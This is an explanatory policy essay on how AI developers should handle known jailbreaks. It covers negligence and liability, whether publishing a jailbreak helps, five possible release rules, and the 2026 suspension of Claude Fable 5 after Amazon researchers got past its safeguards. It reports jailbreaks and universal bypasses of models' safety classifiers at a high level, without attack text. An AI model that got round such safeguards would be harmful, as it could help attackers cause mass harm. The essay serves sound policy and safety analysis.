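If a government learns of a jailbreak from a private report, the developer may be able to argue that it had no chance to know about it. That argument is much weaker if the method was on a public forum before the release. Governments can act without publicity, though, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed.

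### Negligence and foreseeability

Negligence generally depends on whether a company took reasonable care to prevent harm that it could have foreseen. This includes both what the company knew and what a reasonable company in its position would have known. A developer therefore probably couldn't defend itself by saying that its staff never read the forums where the jailbreak was posted.

When a jailbreak is public, a developer's staff can run it, see what it unlocks and train a classifier on it. Every jailbreak is foreseeable in one sense. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But a developer can't work out what to fix just from knowing that some jailbreak must exist.

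Foreseeing a harm doesn't oblige a company to prevent it at any price. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

This shows why publicity matters, though courts don't apply it mechanically. In the invented example, the fix reduces the public jailbreak's expected harm from $20 million to $500,000 a year, so it is worth making if it costs less than $19.5 million. If the jailbreak were secret and stayed secret, the same fix would prevent only $3,800 of expected harm.

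Fixing a jailbreak can block users' harmless requests, which can be a much larger burden than testing. A developer might therefore reasonably leave a public jailbreak open if it unlocks very little and closing it would disrupt a lot of ordinary work, but a decision not to test would be much harder to defend.

A victim who sued would also have to show that the developer's failure caused the harm. The developer could reply that a criminal chose to commit the attack, or that the criminal could have used another model. Courts are more willing to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable, and it is easier to foresee when the jailbreak is public. This weakens the developer's first argument but not the one about other models.

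### Does liability discourage record-keeping?

The prospect of a lawsuit can also make a developer less willing to learn about its models' weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A log showing that a jailbreak worked a week before release would be strong evidence against a developer that released the model anyway.

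AI companies take liability seriously. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with their models. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. OpenAI's testimony shows that a large developer wanted protection from lawsuits, but not that any developer has stopped keeping records to avoid being sued.

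The deterrent to testing is probably weaker for public jailbreaks than for secret ones. If a researcher reports a secret jailbreak privately and the company keeps no record, a plaintiff may never learn that the company was warned. With a public jailbreak, the plaintiff can use the original post to prove that the method existed, so the company gains less by staying ignorant. The company may still be reluctant to test the jailbreak on its own model, because a successful test would prove that the company knew it worked.

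Records can also protect a company. If it tested a public jailbreak, fixed what it could and wrote down why it accepted the remaining risk, it has evidence of reasonable care. Without records, it has to rely on its employees' memories. The developers with the strongest incentive to avoid records are therefore those that expect to find serious problems and don't intend to fix them, and these are also the developers the public would most want to keep records.

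### If other models already give the same help

The most common reason for not worrying about a public jailbreak is that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon researchers' method. If it is true, the jailbreak adds no harm, even if 50,000 people read about it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces better ones.

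This argument is good when the alternative is a scanner, a textbook or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, but weaker when the alternative is another company's jailbroken model. If the same public jailbreak works on two companies' models and attackers don't care which one they use, a fix by only one company sends attackers to the other, and the total harm barely changes. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no harm, so neither has a reason to fix the jailbreak, even though most of the harm would disappear if both did.

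FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. A grader could avoid the circularity by asking what attackers could still do if every developer fixed the jailbreaks that are already public. Neither draft scale appears to require this. Anthropic includes other widely available models in the baseline, and the Forum's draft includes models with fewer safeguards.

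The Forum says that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

### Can publication make people safer?

Some researchers publish a jailbreak to force a quick fix, which can work because public pressure gives the company more reason to hurry. A secret jailbreak may also be more dangerous than a public one if the wrong person holds it. For example, if a researcher sold one on a black market, the buyer would presumably intend to use it.

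Suppose that, in the invented example, the developer would leave a secret jailbreak open for a year but fix a public one in three weeks. If the harm is spread evenly over the year, publishing the jailbreak would cause about $1.2 million of expected harm before the fix and $0.5 million after it, far more than the $4,000 expected if only 20 mostly trustworthy people knew the method.

The answer changes if a capable criminal group may already have the method. Suppose the group would certainly use it, would have an 80% chance of success within the year, and would do $50 million of damage if it succeeded. The expected harm would be $40 million, twice that of the public version with 50,000 readers. Publishing the method and forcing a fix would prevent about $37 million of that harm, so publishing would be better if there were more than a roughly 4% chance that the group had the jailbreak.

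Anthropic's scale handles this case badly. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work gets 0 for discoverability even if the specialists are criminals, because no axis measures the intentions of the people who have it. Staff could raise the level at their discretion, but they would first have to learn who those people were.

A secret jailbreak may also leak. If the hypothetical secret jailbreak had a 10% chance of becoming public at the start of the year and staying unfixed, its expected harm would be about $2 million instead of $4,000. Nearly all of that expected harm would come from the possible leak, so developers shouldn't give a jailbreak low priority just because it is secret today.

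Comparing publication with silence also makes sense only if the developer wouldn't act on a private report. If the developer would fix the jailbreak within three weeks of either a private report or publication, the private report stops the criminal group just as quickly without giving the method to 50,000 other people. The case for publication is strongest when the developer ignores private reports.

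## When should a known jailbreak hold back a release?

A developer that finds a working public jailbreak just before a launch can delay the release until it has a fix, or go ahead anyway. There are at least five rules it could follow:

1. Zero tolerance: hold the release if any known jailbreak works.
2. Universal jailbreaks only: hold it if a known jailbreak works on most requests in a domain of grave harm, such as biological weapons.
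3. The Minimal Standard: hold it if the model fails against attacks that competitors' defences already stop.
4. No added danger: go ahead if the jailbreak gives attackers nothing that other models don't already offer.
5. Layered defence: go ahead if the safeguards together keep misuse slow, costly and easy to detect.

### The case for and against each rule

Zero tolerance, where any working jailbreak blocks release, is simple to check. It also keeps developers, who usually grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, from grading too generously. But almost no model could pass. If a developer tries 500 known jailbreaks, and each independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 500 fail is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. The rule would also favor developers that collect fewer jailbreaks, since each additional one is another chance to fail.

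A well-defended model can pass a rule that counts only universal jailbreaks in the most serious domains. The case for this rule is that serious attacks take many steps, and a narrow jailbreak usually unlocks only one or two of them. But some single answers are dangerous, such as a working exploit for an undiscovered flaw in software that millions of people use. The developer also has to choose a cut-off. With FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests wouldn't hold back a release, even though it would be almost as useful to an attacker who can try again.

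Timm and colleagues designed the Minimal Standard so that nobody has to settle how secure a model should be overall, which would take detailed modelling of attackers and stringent testing. They ask only that developers use defences already common in the industry against attacks that are easy to obtain. Under the standard, no known or readily discoverable version of the listed techniques should reliably produce practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can't easily call this impossible, because Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all withstood the attacks.

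GPT-5.5 also shows why passing isn't enough. Before its release, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for it in only six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards before FAR.AI's test, so the two results don't conflict, but FAR.AI's fixed attacks might well have missed the institute's method. A developer therefore has good reason to hold back a model that fails the standard, but not much reason to release one just because it passes.

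The Minimal Standard is also hard on developers of open-weight models, who could argue that it favours closed ones. But anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is a reason not to publish the weights of a model that is dangerous without them.

The case for the no-added-danger rule is that holding back a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and deprives legitimate users of something useful. One problem is that two companies with vulnerable models can each use the other's to justify release. Another is that small increases add up. Suppose each new model helps attackers 10% more than the best one already available, and tests can't detect a difference that small. Ten releases could each appear to add nothing, but together they would multiply the help by about 2.6 (1.1^10). A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the tools that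 existed on one fixed date.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a layered defence for Fable 5, meant to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to develop, and use monitoring to shut down attacks that succeeded. This approach doesn't depend on the model resisting every jailbreak. If an attack takes ten steps and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching the attacker at each, only about 11% of attacks get through all ten (0.8^10). At 2% per step, about 82% do.

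A public jailbreak weakens layered defence because attackers don't have to find their own, so more depends on monitoring. The rule that a system should be slow and difficult to attack is also vague, because a developer could say this of almost any system unless it decides beforehand how many hours an expert team should need to break it and how quickly monitoring should notice an attack.

### Danger before and after safeguards

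Only the no-added-danger rule considers what the model could help somebody do, and only by comparison with other models. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a model twice, once in a version that refuses nothing, to see what it can do, and once with its safeguards on, to see what it will do. It distinguishes four cases.

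| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests with safeguards on | Often helps despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model comes out |
| Dangerous abilities | May be safe as a hosted service with restrictions, but not as open weights | Hold back every kind of release until the safeguards are stronger |

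The grid shows why the same jailbreak can be tolerable in one model and a reason to hold back the next. If a developer carries a weakness over from a model without dangerous abilities to one that has them, the new model belongs in the bottom right. A newly published jailbreak can also move a model from the left column to the right overnight, without any change to the model.

The grid treats danger as yes or no, but real models fall in between. Using it still requires two kinds of evidence that companies rarely published together when the paper came out in March 2025. At the time, Anthropic mainly reported what its models could do before safeguards were added, while Google mainly reported what its own models did after safeguards were added. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured hacking ability with the safeguards off and tested separately how well the safeguards held up.

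### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 led the US government to explicitly limit the release of a leading AI model for the first time, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic disputed the claim.

Meanwhile, Amazon researchers testing the model found their own way past its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including Anthropic's competitors'. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's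 Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, could use either model. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had shut off both models for everyone.

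More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the terms.

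The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then, the company had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The government can impose the licence requirement again if Anthropic breaks these commitments.

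### Why the government acted

The evidence points to Amazon rather than Pliny's viral posts, which Hall blamed in a piece for 0DIN. The government said only that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies that partner as Amazon. The posts may have made officials more receptive, but neither account describes them as a factor.

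Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to cause trouble for it. This makes a sincere security concern more plausible than an attempt to hurt a rival.

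Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details of the threat.

Other officials objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that chief executive Dario Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that Anthropic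 had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen.

That last complaint would apply to every developer, because no company can rule out jailbreaks. The criticism of Anthropic's response is fairer. The company later blocked the reported method in less than three weeks, and it could have immediately offered to do so while still arguing that the method was harmless. But if officials really gave it 90 minutes and no details, it had little time to offer anything.

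Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These tests are strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were already available from other models, but weaker evidence about what somebody might have obtained by spending weeks on the same technique.

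Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders need a model to answer. The Decoder reports that she didn't consider the method a jailbreak. Anthropic chose her, but more than 80 of her industry colleagues also wanted the restrictions lifted.

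The legal basis for the order was uncertain. The Commerce Department used a power over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts said that export rules don't cover remote access, which is how people use Fable 5. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

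### Applying the rules to three models

The table applies the five rules to Fable 5 as it was at launch and to the two models that did worst in FAR.AI's test.

| Rule | Claude Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Universal jailbreaks only | Release | Hold | Hold |
| Minimal Standard | Probably release | Hold | Hold |
| No added danger | Release, judging by Amazon's method | Unclear | Unclear |
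| Layered defence | Probably release | Probably hold | Probably hold |

Fable 5 fails a zero-tolerance standard because at least 11 of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks worked on it. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also fail, and far more of the jailbreaks worked on them. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to everyone. A zero-tolerance standard probably would have that effect.

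Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by launch, or by June 30. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one and was still working when Anthropic released the model. A developer following the universal-jailbreak rule also has to decide whether to wait for testers who are getting close. A week's delay might have shown whether the Institute could find one, but skilled testers can nearly always make use of another week.

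Fable 5 probably met the Minimal Standard at launch, but this is uncertain because FAR.AI tested the model after its return, with the new classifier in place. The closest evidence for the launch version is the outside partner's test, in which all 30 public jailbreaks failed on cyber requests.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail more clearly. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both in the same four domains (chemical, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber). Each company could therefore claim that its model adds little to what the other already offers. FAR.AI also didn't check the answers' accuracy, so it is unclear whether either model passes the no-added-danger rule.

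Outsiders can't easily judge the layered defences of any of the three models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took few resources to jailbreak, but SpaceXAI and Google might still detect an attacker afterwards. FAR.AI completed its tests on all three models, so monitoring evidently didn't stop the tests, but companies may treat a known tester differently from a stranger.

The government therefore withdrew Fable 5, the model that did best under these rules. It seems to have done so because Fable 5 was more dangerous without safeguards than other models were. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration.

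This reasoning fits the bottom row of Bowen and colleagues' grid, where strong safeguards matter most. It would justify a stricter rule for Fable 5 than for Grok 4.5. But it doesn't justify zero tolerance, because as far as Anthropic could tell from its tests, the Amazon researchers' method didn't unlock the abilities that put Mythos above the bar. The official's view could also leave weaker models with no rule, even if a universal jailbreak got one of them to help with a chemical weapon.

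The Minimal Standard and the universal-jailbreak rule work well together for models with dangerous abilities. Under both rules, Fable 5 could have been released, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had to be held back if their abilities were dangerous. For narrow jailbreaks, the developer could then ask what each adds compared with ordinary tools and with models that nobody can repair or withdraw.

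It also makes sense to set a lower threshold for delaying a release than for withdrawing a model. By June 12, people had been using Fable 5 for three days, and the shutdown interrupted their work for nearly three weeks. A delay before June 9 would have disappointed customers without breaking anything they had built. Anthropic's objection to a recall over a narrow jailbreak would therefore be weaker if applied to a short delay.

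### The thresholds companies use

Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, so the statement would still be true if testers had found a high-severity jailbreak, one level below. Readers would learn more from the number of jailbreaks found at each level.

Anthropic's formal thresholds are based on what a model can do. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it meets its legal duties, has two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques, but large operations still depend on people. A Tier 2 model can run entire operations on its own and develop new attack techniques. The tiers help determine which safeguards Anthropic needs before a broad release. Anthropic placed the model behind Fable 5.1 in Tier 1, judged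 that it was getting closer to Tier 2, and chose to add safeguards that block offensive uses.

Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

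Anthropic also used a version of the no-added-danger rule. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1's classifiers pass flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers were triggered consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. But a jailbreak that got past the classifiers would reach Fable 5.1, the stronger model, so the conclusion depends on separate evidence that such jailbreaks are rare.

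OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to ability in a similar way. Before release, a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked domain needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework's second version, from April 2025, also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions sensibly limit the argument that other models are just as bad, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

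SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, said in its August 2025 risk management framework that it would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it gets a model to answer more than 15 in 20. Whether such a threshold would hold back a model like Grok 4.5 therefore depends almost entirely on which jailbreaks the company includes in its test.

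### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal release rule. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company may release a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code also requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

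Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. The Code doesn't specify an attack success rate or a list of attacks, so each company initially decides what "sufficiently robust" means. At least for a model with dangerous abilities, it would be hard to argue that safeguards are sufficiently robust if random combinations of mostly public techniques defeat them for a few hundred dollars.

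California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they review the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents, but a jailbreak that testers found and nobody misused would generally not count as one. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could violate it by publicly denying a dangerous jailbreak it knew about.

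SB 53 also limits the argument that a release adds no danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than another foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 1, 2027, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the jailbreak tests promised in its framework, which would make even a vague framework somewhat more useful.

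The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models. Ten days later, the government used export law to stop Fable 5. Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch and told Axios it had received explicit approval to release the model. The testing and approval did not protect the company from a finding made a few days later.

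The government has also limited a release without citing a jailbreak. Gold reports that in June the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners at first because of its advanced capabilities. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

Anthropic has since promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff. It also wants laws that apply the same rules to every leading developer, and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a process would improve on what happened on June 12, when nobody outside the government could tell which rule Anthropic had broken. To make it predictable, officials would have to publish how capable a model must be to be covered and which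 kinds of jailbreak are serious enough to stop a release.

### Jailbreaks published after testing ends

Testing has to stop some time before a launch, and somebody may publish a new jailbreak in between. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after SecureBio received the corrected version, and a new technique can spread widely in that time.

A developer can't be sure of covering every public jailbreak by testing for longer, because another may appear the day after testing ends. But it can keep watching public sources until the launch and try each new technique on the final system. A first check needs only a few dozen harmful requests in each of the most serious domains, and software can send them and grade the responses in hours. If the jailbreak fails, staff should try a few reworded versions before moving on.

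If a known jailbreak works on the new model, the length of time a fix would delay the release matters as much as the severity of the harm. Suppose a public jailbreak would cause $20 million of expected harm in a year if nobody fixed it. That is about $55,000 a day, so launching three days before the fix is ready would add about $164,000 of expected harm. A developer might reasonably launch on time and deploy the fix later. If the jailbreak could do a thousand times as much harm, launching three days early would add about $164 million of expected harm, and the developer should wait.

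A short delay is often realistic. Sangfor can update a guard model within a day, although a large developer may need longer to test a new classifier across all its products. In the meantime, the developer could admit only vetted users or widen the classifier's safety margin around the affected subject. If these measures can't close a universal jailbreak in a domain where misuse could cause grave harm, the developer should postpone the launch.

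The developer should also try the new jailbreak on the models it already offers, and fix those first if it works, because people are already using them. Delaying the new model prevents only the extra harm that its greater abilities would allow.

A system card finished before the jailbreak appeared will be out of date. The developer can include the date it last checked the model against public jailbreaks and add a note if a later one works. Signatories of the EU Code, however, must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. A public universal jailbreak for biological weapons would almost certainly qualify, whether it appeared shortly before or after the launch.
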